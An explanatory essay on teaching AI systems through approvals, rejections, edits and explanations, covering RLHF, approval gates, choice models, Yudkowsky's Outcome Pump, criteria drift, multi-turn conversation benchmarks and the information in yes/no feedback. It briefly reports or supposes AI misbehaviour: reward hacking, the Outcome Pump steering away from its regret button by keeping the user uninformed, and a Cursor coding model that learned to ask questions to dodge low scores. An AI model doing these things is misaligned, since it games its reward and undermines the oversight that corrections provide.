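# Correcting AI systems by interactive teaching, and the limits of yes/no feedback

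## Teaching a machine by approving, rejecting and correcting its outputs

In interactive teaching, a person reacts to what an AI system does, and the reaction changes what the system does next. The person may approve, reject or edit an output, push a robot's arm aside, or explain what went wrong. The alternative is to write a specification in advance, which states what the person wants in words, rules or a mathematical function that scores behaviour. Reacting is often easier, because people can judge work that they could neither specify nor do themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help.

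Suppose an AI assistant drafts an email to a client who has asked for a delivery date, and the user clicks "reject". The tone may have been too informal, the date may have been wrong, or the assistant may have addressed the email to the wrong client. Or the draft may have been fine, but the user wants to phone the client first. The click is the same in all four cases, so the system learns very little about the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the system, including what they have not said and may not yet have worked out.

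Hospitals have tried something close to this kind of teaching. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians through 16 weeks and 919 messages for which software had drafted a reply. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases and from a blank page in the other 42%. Those percentages don't show why they chose one or the other, and the reasons vary. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* lists complaints about a robotic tone, relevance, wordiness and disruption to workflow. People also disagree about what counts as a fault. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, an "overly nice" tone put some physicians off, while another said the empathy made them feel better about sending the message.

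Acceptance is nearly as hard to interpret. Of the 529 replies that clinicians began from a draft, 57% kept a tenth or less of the suggested text, but a log that recorded only whether the clinician used the draft would show all of them as approvals.

### From a reaction to a changed policy

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action or output in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A reward is a number that a person or a program assigns to an output or action, such as +1 for an approved email and −1 for a rejected one. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase its average reward.

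The methods that made this kind of training popular for language models use a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, π is the policy, *s* is the situation and *a* is the model's output. The gradient term is the direction in which to move θ to make this output more likely. Ψ measures how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely in that situation if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

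A toy example shows how differently approvals and rejections work here. Suppose a policy can write an email in three styles, each with one adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. It writes a chatty email 60% of the time, a formal one 30% and a terse one 10%. The user rejects a chatty draft, so Ψ is −1, and training takes one step of size 1. The chatty style drops to 44%, the formal style rises to 44% and the terse style rises to 12%. The formal style gained the most because it was already the second most likely, not because the user asked for it, and the rejection does little for a user who wanted a terse email. If the user had instead approved a formal draft, one step would have raised that style from 30% to 59%.

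In practice, rewards that take only two values make updates erratic, so trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. Ψ then measures whether an output did better or worse than usual. Training can also run for thousands or millions of batches of outputs, far more than people could rate. Trainers therefore often fit a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as rewards. This arrangement is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It allows reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose.

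The update in its basic form is valid only with on-policy data, meaning reactions to the current policy's own outputs. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the reactions already collected are to the outputs of an earlier version. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their company, which makes a code editor, therefore has to put each new version in front of users before it can train further. Some algorithms take several steps on one batch by reweighting the older outputs, but they limit how far the policy may move before fresh data comes in.

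### Kinds of reaction, from silence to explanation

The reactions below run roughly from least to most informative.

| Reaction | In the email case | What the system still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The user closes the window | Whether the user judged the draft at all |
| Yes or no | The user clicks "reject" | Which part failed, and what would have been better |
| Score | 2 out of 5 | Which part failed, and what this user means by a 2 |
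| Comparison | The user prefers draft B to draft A | Which difference mattered, and whether B is any good |
| Edit or push | The user changes the recipient | Why, and whether to do the same next time |
| Explanation | "I need to phone her first" | Whether that holds for other clients, or next month |

Binary feedback is a reaction with two possible values, such as yes/no, accept/reject or thumbs-up/thumbs-down. It is a type of evaluative feedback, as are scores and comparisons. Evaluative feedback is any reaction that rates an output without showing what the system should have done instead. Edits, pushes and explanations of what should change are corrections.

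The order is only rough. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, also classes a choice between two outputs as binary, since the person has only two options. Such a choice is still more informative than a thumbs-down, because it gives the system a preferred alternative. A designer may also read silence as agreement when a person could have objected but did not. A voluntary thumbs-down probably marks a stronger opinion than one given in reply to a prompt, because most users never press the button.

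Even approval can mean many things. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) let people mark the passages they liked in a model's answer and say why. They could pick from twenty reasons or write their own. The listed reasons included that the passage answered the question, cited the source document, flagged a caveat, admitted uncertainty or was a little funny. A thumbs-up on the whole answer doesn't show which passages the person liked or why.

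An edit shows much of what the person correcting the output wanted changed. In one exchange from the hospital study, the AI draft told a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The clinician's message opened with sympathy, mentioned the specific test the patient was due to take, and advised waiting four weeks. A reader comparing the two texts can see that the tone, the interval and the attention to this patient's case all changed, but can't tell whether four weeks is this clinician's rule for that test or a judgement about this patient.

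Explanations can close such gaps, but only as far as they add something the learner could not have worked out alone. *Seq@K* (2026) gave language models repeated attempts at a task, with feedback in between. On two coding benchmarks, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher when told only that it had failed than when it retried independently, because it could work out why its code had failed. On DKR, which grades answers against a rubric, the same pass/fail feedback added about one point on average across six models. Written critiques on DKR did no better than independent retries when the critic had not seen the rubric. When the critic had seen it, the models fixed many more of the criteria they had missed.

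An explanation can also leave open which later situations the correction should apply to. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The correction makes clear how to fix the recipe, but a trainer who applied it to everyone who asks for pasta would make the system worse.

More detailed feedback also takes the person more time and thought, which is a large part of why the thumbs-up is still used. The detail may then be lost in training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that the usual training pipeline reduces a written critique to a single number before learning from it, which discards most of what the critic wrote.

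### Stopping one action, or changing later ones

A "no" can block a single action, or it can be a training signal that changes how the system behaves afterwards.

LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents (programs in which a language model acts through tools such as email or a database), has a typical approval gate. When the model proposes an action that the developer has marked for review, the software halts the agent, saves its state and waits. The reviewer then answers what amounts to a permission prompt, a request to approve or deny one action before the agent takes it. If the reviewer approves an email, the agent sends it as written. The reviewer can also edit the email first, for example by changing the recipient. If the reviewer rejects it, the software skips the action and returns a message to the agent, which can then try something else. The rejection may well influence the rest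 of that session, but it doesn't update the model's policy, and unless someone stores the rejection, the next session starts from the same point as this one.

A user who gives a finished chat answer a thumbs-down has already read it, so the click stops nothing and matters only if somebody uses it to train a model.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a system should learn from a gate's refusals. If a person hits a robot's off switch in a panic, the robot should stop, and it should also infer that whatever it was about to do was very bad, so that it avoids the same disaster next time. This is plainly right for disasters, but the email case is harder, because a user may block a good draft when the moment is wrong. That user has used the gate correctly, but a trainer who feeds the refusal back as a −1 teaches the policy to write worse emails.

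### Reactions as choices

Whether a refusal teaches the right lesson depends on what the learner takes it to mean. Jeon and colleagues offer one general answer for every rung of the ladder: treat the reaction as a choice from a set of reactions that the person could have given, and assume that people are likelier to choose what serves their goal better. In its simpler form the model is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

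*C* is the set of possible reactions, and *c\** is the one the person gave. The reward function *r* represents the person's goal, which the learner cannot see and tries to infer. Since *r* scores behaviour rather than reactions, a grounding function ψ maps each reaction to the behaviour it stands for. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, their choices become closer to error-free.

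When the feedback is a yes or no, the person chooses from the set {+1, −1}. The +1 stands for what the system did, and the −1 for what the person expected it to do, because experiments suggest that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. If the draft is worth 1 to the user, the email they had in mind is worth 3 and β is 1, the chance of a rejection under the model is 88%.

When a user rejects a drafted email, the learner does not see the email the user wanted. Suppose the problem could be the tone, date, recipient or timing, all equally likely and equally serious. Each would make a rejection equally probable, so after the rejection each is still 25% likely to be the problem. The learner only becomes more confident that something was wrong.

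For an edit, the set of options is everything the user could have turned the draft into. Suppose there are only four possible repairs, one for each suspected fault, and the repair that fixes the true fault is worth 3 more to the user than any other. With β at 1, the user makes the right repair 87% of the time. A learner that sees the user change the recipient can therefore raise its probability that the recipient was wrong from 25% to 87% after a single edit.

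Nobody observes the set of options a person chooses from. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) adds that for some reactions the set is enormous or infinite, which makes the formula hard to apply directly. A more cautious learner treats an edit as a choice between two options, the original and the edited version, and concludes only that the edited version is better. This suits a user in a hurry, who fixes the address and leaves a clumsy sentence in place without endorsing it.

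When an interface offers several kinds of feedback, a learner can also draw evidence from which kind the user picks. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct an agent's route across a grid or switch the agent off. When every available correction led through lava, the person switched the agent off, and a learner that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. When the simulated person chose at random between correcting and switching off, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with badly distorted beliefs. Similarly, a user who rejects a drafted email instead of editing it may be signalling that no edit would save it, or may just be in a hurry.

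The model is still standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for both demonstrations and off switches. Its weak point is β, which usually represents human error as random noise of a fixed size, although people err in predictable directions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each human choice was to reflect a known cognitive bias, and lowers β for the suspect ones. Models trained this way preferred the unbiased answer more often, even though three in four of the training labels favoured the biased one. However, most of the test questions had right answers, unlike questions such as what tone to use in an email to a client.

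Horter and colleagues also state the premise of the whole approach, which is that people already have a reward function, or can at least reasonably be modelled as if they did. That premise does not fit well with a user who realises only after reading the draft that they would rather not write to this client at all.

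## Why people cannot fully say in advance what they want

Even a sincere and simple request leaves out most of what matters to the person making it. Because people cannot write down everything they want from a system before it starts work, they have to do more than correct its blunders.

### A wish with a regret button

The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user describes an outcome, the pump gives every possible future some probability of a reset, and time keeps restarting until a future survives. If a future *o* would ordinarily have probability *p(o)*, and the pump resets it with probability *q(o)*, the user ends up there with probability

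$$P(o) \;\propto\; p(o)\,\big(1 - q(o)\big)$$

If a fair coin is flipped, with a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, tails comes up 99 times in 100.

A wheelchair user's mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take requests in English, so the wheelchair user identifies her with a photograph and asks for futures in which she is far from the centre of the building, the further the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which satisfies the request. The wheelchair user didn't think to forbid this plan because a human rescuer would never consider it.

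The wisher can add a clause that makes the pump reset any future in which the building's materials scatter too widely, but then the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky's mock-legal version of the wish also rules out crumbling the walls until the building has no boundaries, and having a rescue worker carry out her body after the fire. Each clause forbids one event, but the wisher objects to the event's result, which other events can also produce.

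Even if the wish specifies that the mother end up outside and alive, the pump could deliver her with terrible burns, so the wish also needs to mention her health and state of mind. It must also cover trade-offs. Most people would let the family dog die to save her, but not a stranger. Yudkowsky asks whether they would let a convicted murderer die, and whether the answer changes if the mother has eighteen months to live. A list of good and bad outcomes doesn't settle such cases without weights, and the right weights depend on circumstances the wisher hasn't imagined. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

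That seems too strong for a pump that only weakly favors some futures. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her much further. If the pump is equally likely to keep any future in which she is outside, the firefighter remains 1,000 times more likely than the explosion. If it is 100,000 times more likely to keep the explosion because she ends up further away, the explosion becomes 100 times more likely than the firefighter. Much of the danger comes from favoring greater distance. The fall from the window is harder to dismiss, because people do fall from burning buildings, and even a mild preference for "outside" makes that more likely. Yudkowsky exempts genies that are neither very powerful nor very intelligent, and a program that only drafts emails is probably one of those.

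The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, an almost pure form of binary feedback. For every wish, the pump automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button. The user can't remember ever pressing it. After the explosion, a burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the button.

The pump steers away from presses of the button, and a press requires more than regret. The user also has to find out what happened and be able to reach the button. If nobody presses it without regret, then

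$$P(\text{press}) = P(\text{regret}) \times P(\text{press} \mid \text{regret})$$

and lowering either factor will do. Suppose that in one set of futures the user regrets 2% of outcomes and always presses the button. That makes presses 2% likely. In another set the user regrets 90% of outcomes but manages to press the button after only one in a hundred of them, so presses are 0.9% likely. The pump favours the second set. It needn't kill anyone to get there, since a user who never learns what happened won't press the button either.

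In a later retelling, *Value is complex and fragile*, the button instead rolls back time, and the wisher rewords the wish and tries again. This is much closer to the approval gate on an email agent. This button is safer as long as the wisher survives to press it, but each press undoes only one outcome, and the wisher still has to work out how to reword the wish.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information a system's own goals would have to contain, and that it never claimed a machine would be unable to understand or predict human values. He is answering the common objection that machines no longer need to be told what people value, since a current language model, asked how to get someone out of a burning building, won't suggest blowing up the gas main. A system could know that the wisher would be horrified by the explosion and still cause it, if its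 only goal were to get the person far from the building.

The disagreement is then about whether developers can get a system to act on what it knows about people. Optimists point out that a language model's judgement of outcomes could serve as the goal. Others worry that a system optimising hard for that judgement would find outcomes the model overrates, which is reward hacking again. The optimists have a good point about everyday requests, because models now supply much of what nearly everyone wants but doesn't say. But an email assistant can't infer from general knowledge of people that a particular user would rather phone a particular client.

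### Goals and mistakes can produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn what people want but cannot say in advance by watching them, working backwards from what they do to the reward function they are pursuing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that watching is not enough, however long it goes on.

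One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if his two hidden cards are both tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she pays to see his cards. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet either would lead a rational Alice to call.

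More hands would help an observer who already assumes that Alice thinks roughly as other people do, but the theorem concerns an observer who doesn't assume this. A person's planner, *p*, is the procedure that turns their goals into actions. It takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy π, so *p(R)* = π. Even if the observer knows π perfectly and can predict everything Alice will ever do, every pair (*p*, *R*) that yields π remains a possible explanation. Such a pair exists for any reward function, because *p* could be a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

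These explanations all predict the same behaviour:

| What Alice wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Money | Sensibly, with some human biases |
| To lose money | By the same reasoning turned upside down, so that she picks what would suit the opposite goal |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore goals |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks what she wants most |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks what she wants least |

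Scientists usually break ties of this sort with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length *K* of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation of Alice has to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than π itself. The last three rows add only a few instructions to π. For the habit explanation, written (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), this gives

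$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, where *c* is small in any reasonable programming language. The sensible explanation in the first row also has to record which of Alice's actions are errors and how bad they are, so it is probably longer. That last step is a conjecture. Its support is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. The second row needs no such conjecture. Getting from the first row to the second takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly tell a wish for money from a wish to lose it.

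An assumption about how goals and behaviour are connected can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The choice model of Jeon and colleagues, for example, takes β to be positive, so people are more likely to choose what serves their goals better. That rules out the Alice who reasons backwards, but it also makes a consistent mistake look like a preference, so a user who keeps misreading dates appears to want the wrong ones. A learner could instead assume particular biases, or start from roughly rational behaviour and adjust. It could also examine the process that produces the choices. If Alice were a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above 50%, she would seem to be after money. If she estimated them from Bob's manner and called when they were below 50%, she would seem to be after Bob. But this works only if the program's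 variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

Feedback is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. A click on "reject" fits a user who disliked the draft, and also a user who liked it but reliably presses the wrong button. Designers sensibly ignore the second possibility, but they can't justify doing so from the clicks alone. People can still infer what others want because they share assumptions, and a machine needs such assumptions too.

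### Criteria that change during grading

Alice at least knows what she wants. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people who were still working out what they wanted. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check large numbers of language-model outputs automatically. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

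The researchers used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners with experience building products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to use the tool while thinking aloud. Their task was to check GPT-3.5-Turbo's output on 100 tweets. The model was instructed to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, describe each one in a sentence, and not extract hashtags.

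The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had a rule that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke it, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the extracted items were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes listed "#Nike" as "Nike", and was no longer sure whether the ban on hashtags covered that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

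Two other people disagreed about names that came from hashtags, such as #Nike. One wanted Nike left out of the list, while the other wanted it included without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character, so it suited only one of them.

Drift in people's criteria also makes their grades an unreliable record of what they want. One participant twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Others went back and changed their earlier grades. Training a model on all the grades would mix judgments made before and after people changed their minds.

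This was a small study, and the task was not the participants' own. People who had never cared about names in tweets may have had no settled view, and developers working on their own products might drift less. With more time, participants' criteria might also have stopped changing, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to what this model produced, and a new model would produce something else. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes students make.

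Asking people for criteria can still help. In a separate comparison on product descriptions, checks based on criteria a person had chosen caught 73% of the bad outputs, while a fully automatic system caught 49% with more than twice as many checks. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs.

### Requirements that arrive over several messages

People who discover their requirements as they go will start with a vague request and add to it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions came from existing tests of coding, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to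 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before it receives the information about melting will probably give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the tested model often had several tries. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers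 put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let the researchers separate ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = S_{90}, \qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}$$

Aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their scores on the same request typically differed by 50 points between the best and worst runs.

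The transcripts suggest that models did worse because they answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong answers when the missing facts arrived. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem. But neither model did noticeably worse at translation when each message added two more sentences to translate, presumably because the new sentences didn't require changes to the old ones. The problem arises when a later message changes the whole answer, as corrections often do.

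Restating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77 on four of the tasks, compared with 93 with the complete instruction. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation. They expect larger losses with real people, who change their minds and may never supply every detail. That is plausible, but real users can also say that an answer is wrong, whereas the simulated user's role was to supply the next requirement.

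Newer models do better, but the problem remains. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model and the task, and a high score on complete instructions didn't predict a small loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents before answering, found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

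Li and colleagues also tested how much of the damage comes from a model's own earlier answers. When they replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again, scores rose by less than 3 points out of 100 on average. In 237 conversations chosen because they had gone badly, replacing a single reply improved the result 64% of the time. However, a conversation counted as improved if any one of several replacements worked, and some would have improved if simply rerun without changes. Early wrong answers evidently explain only part of the damage.

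In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute models' trouble in these conversations to a failure to grasp what the user means rather than a lack of ability. A training experiment in *Found in Conversation*, by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), fits that view. They first trained small models to hold back or ask for the missing detail until they had enough to answer, but this made the models hold back too much. They then gave each model the same problem in two forms, split across messages and as a single list, and trained its answers to the split version to match its answers to the list. On arithmetic, the models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message scores. The training used no solutions from a stronger model, so the models must already have had the ability.

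### Asking before acting

If a model can learn to wait, it can also learn to ask questions, which might spare the user a correction later. Today's agents seldom ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or made vague the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the original constraints, including those it had never seen.

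| What the agent was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if its questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an estimate because nobody replied to the agents. For each run in which the agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same agent with complete instructions. This assumes that every question would have gotten the agent all the missing information, so the estimate tends to overstate the benefit of asking.

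An agent can usually tell that something is missing when it hasn't been given a goal, but not when it hasn't been given the constraints, so it finishes the job and breaks a rule it never saw. Some of those rules would have been hard for anyone to guess. One task, for example, left out a ban on using certain tools that read private profiles. Still, these failures show a limit of the optimistic reply to Yudkowsky, because these are capable models and their general knowledge didn't supply the missing restrictions.

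The harness mattered more than the model. Agents in one harness asked questions in 27% of the runs with something blurred or missing, and agents in the other three did so in 9 to 11%. Simply telling a model to ask doesn't work well either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models then either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their remedy trains the two skills with separate rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous. The other measures how much the user's reply *u* raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer *y\**, given the conversation *h*:

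$$\text{gain} = \log p(y^* \mid h, u) - \log p(y^* \mid h)$$

A vague question earns little, because the reply to it barely changes the probability.

Rewards can also teach a model to ask questions for the wrong reason. One of the coding models behind the editor Cursor, for example, learned to ask them to avoid low scores. Questions also take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied underspecified programming tasks, warns that replies to unnecessary questions can add irrelevant material to the model's context and cancel out the benefit of asking.

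In most of this research, the agent can also question someone who knows all the answers. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with information removed, the tool that answers the agent's questions has access to the original, complete instruction. The developer who became unsure about "Nike" had no such document, and could only have guessed if EvalGen had raised the hashtag question before grading began.

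## How much a yes or a no can tell a learner

A yes or no may give a learner almost no information, even when the user knows exactly what they want, never changes their mind and never clicks the wrong button. How much the learner gets depends on what the user is saying yes or no to.

### An email with 1,024 versions

Suppose an email has ten features, each with two settings, such as formal or informal, long or short, and with or without a delivery date. The features are independent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. The user wants exactly one of them, and the learner has no idea which.

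If the user only accepts or rejects whole drafts, and accepts only when all ten features are right, each rejection rules out a single version. A draft with nine features right gets the same "no" as a draft with none, so the learner can do no better than work through the list. It may need 1,023 rejections before only one version is left. On average it needs about 512 tries:

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+1024}{1024} = 512.5$$

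If the learner can instead ask about one feature at a time ("Should it be formal?"), the user still says only yes or no, but each answer halves the list, from 1,024 to 512 to 256 and so on, so ten answers are enough.

A user could also name one wrong feature in each draft. The learner then switches that feature to its other setting and changes nothing else. No feature needs switching twice, so ten corrections are always enough, and a random first draft needs five on average.

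This works so well because each feature has only two settings. If the feature is the recipient and the user has 50 clients, "wrong client" still leaves 49. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a general version of the problem, in which a learner looks for a hidden sequence of *L* steps and each step has *S* candidates. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each attempt's success is still uncertain after all the earlier feedback. Here are their formulas, with the email's features in place of steps:

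| What the user supplies | Difficulty grows with | 10 features, 2 settings each | 10 features, 5 settings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether everything is right | *S*^*L* | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |
| Which feature is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 20 | 50 |
| The first wrong feature and its right setting | *L* | 10 | 10 |
| The whole right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas ignore constant factors, so the second row gives 20 for an email that needs at most ten corrections. The biggest saving comes from learning where the mistake is. Learning how to fix it matters more as the number of settings grows. But these results assume that the learner can tell which possibilities a remark rules out, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that language models always can.

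### The least number of answers, and what each is worth

No choice of yes/no questions can guarantee finding the right email in fewer than ten answers. A learner that receives *q* answers can see at most 2^*q* different sequences of yes and no, and each sequence leads it to one conclusion. To be able to reach any of *N* conclusions, it needs

$$2^q \ge N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \ge \log_2 N$$

Nine yes/no answers can form only 512 different sequences, so with 1,024 versions, some must share a sequence, and the learner would have to guess between them. This is true even if each question is chosen based on earlier answers, because the 512 sequences already include every path the conversation could take.

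Whole-draft rejections fall so far short of this limit because the learner can nearly always predict them. Information theory measures an answer by how surprising it is. An answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin flip carries one bit and a certainty carries none. If the learner expects a yes with probability *p*, the average information in the reply is its entropy:

$$h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

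A yes/no answer gives the most information on average, one bit, when the probability of a yes, *p*, is ½, as it is for a question about a single feature of the email. The first whole draft has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A yes to it would give the learner ten bits, but a no gives only 0.0014 bits, and the average is about 0.011 bits.

Later rejections give more information because fewer versions remain. *Discussion of Twenty Questions Problem* (2009) adds up the information from successive guesses about which of 20 boxes holds a ball. The first miss gives log₂(20/19) bits, the next gives log₂(19/18), and so on. Added up the same way, the first 512 rejections of the email supply exactly one bit, as much as the user would have supplied by answering "Should it be formal?"

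The formula is symmetrical, so an expected approval carries as little information as an equally expected rejection. If a user accepts 99% of an assistant's drafts, each click carries about 0.08 bits on average. A yes or no can never average more than one bit, however long the output is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning for language models often gives a single success-or-failure reward for an output of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict existing text, every token provides a signal.

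### What a counterexample adds to a "no"

Much of the theory of learning from questions goes back to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). In that paper, the learner has a list of candidate sets, and the concept is the one the teacher has in mind. For an email assistant, the concept could be all the emails a user would be willing to send.

In a membership query, the learner presents one item and asks whether it belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set and asks whether it is the concept. If it isn't, the teacher says no and gives a counterexample, an item in one of the two sets but not the other. In Angluin's illustration, the concept is all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. For a membership query, the learner shows two hands and asks whether the first one wins. For an equivalence query, the learner might propose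 that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the proposed rule but loses.

Angluin shows that these queries can be almost useless when every candidate set contains a single item. The items in the proof are strings of *n* binary digits, so *n* = 10 corresponds to the email with 1,024 versions. The teacher in the proof hasn't picked a target. It says no to every string the learner asks about and crosses that string off the list of possible targets. For an equivalence query, it also returns the same string as the counterexample. The replies never contradict each other, because any string still on the list could be the target. Each query removes at most one string, so the learner may need 2^*n* − 1 queries, or 1,023 for the email.

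That teacher chose the least helpful counterexample available. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, note that a wrong guess here differs from the target in exactly two items, the email the learner proposed and the email the user wants. If the teacher picks between them at random, half of all counterexamples reveal the email the user wants. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, prove that for any finite list of *n* concepts, a learner given random counterexamples needs at most log₂ *n* equivalence queries on average. This offers little help to the designer of an email assistant, because a user who flags a bad draft is pointing at the draft, which is the unhelpful counterexample.

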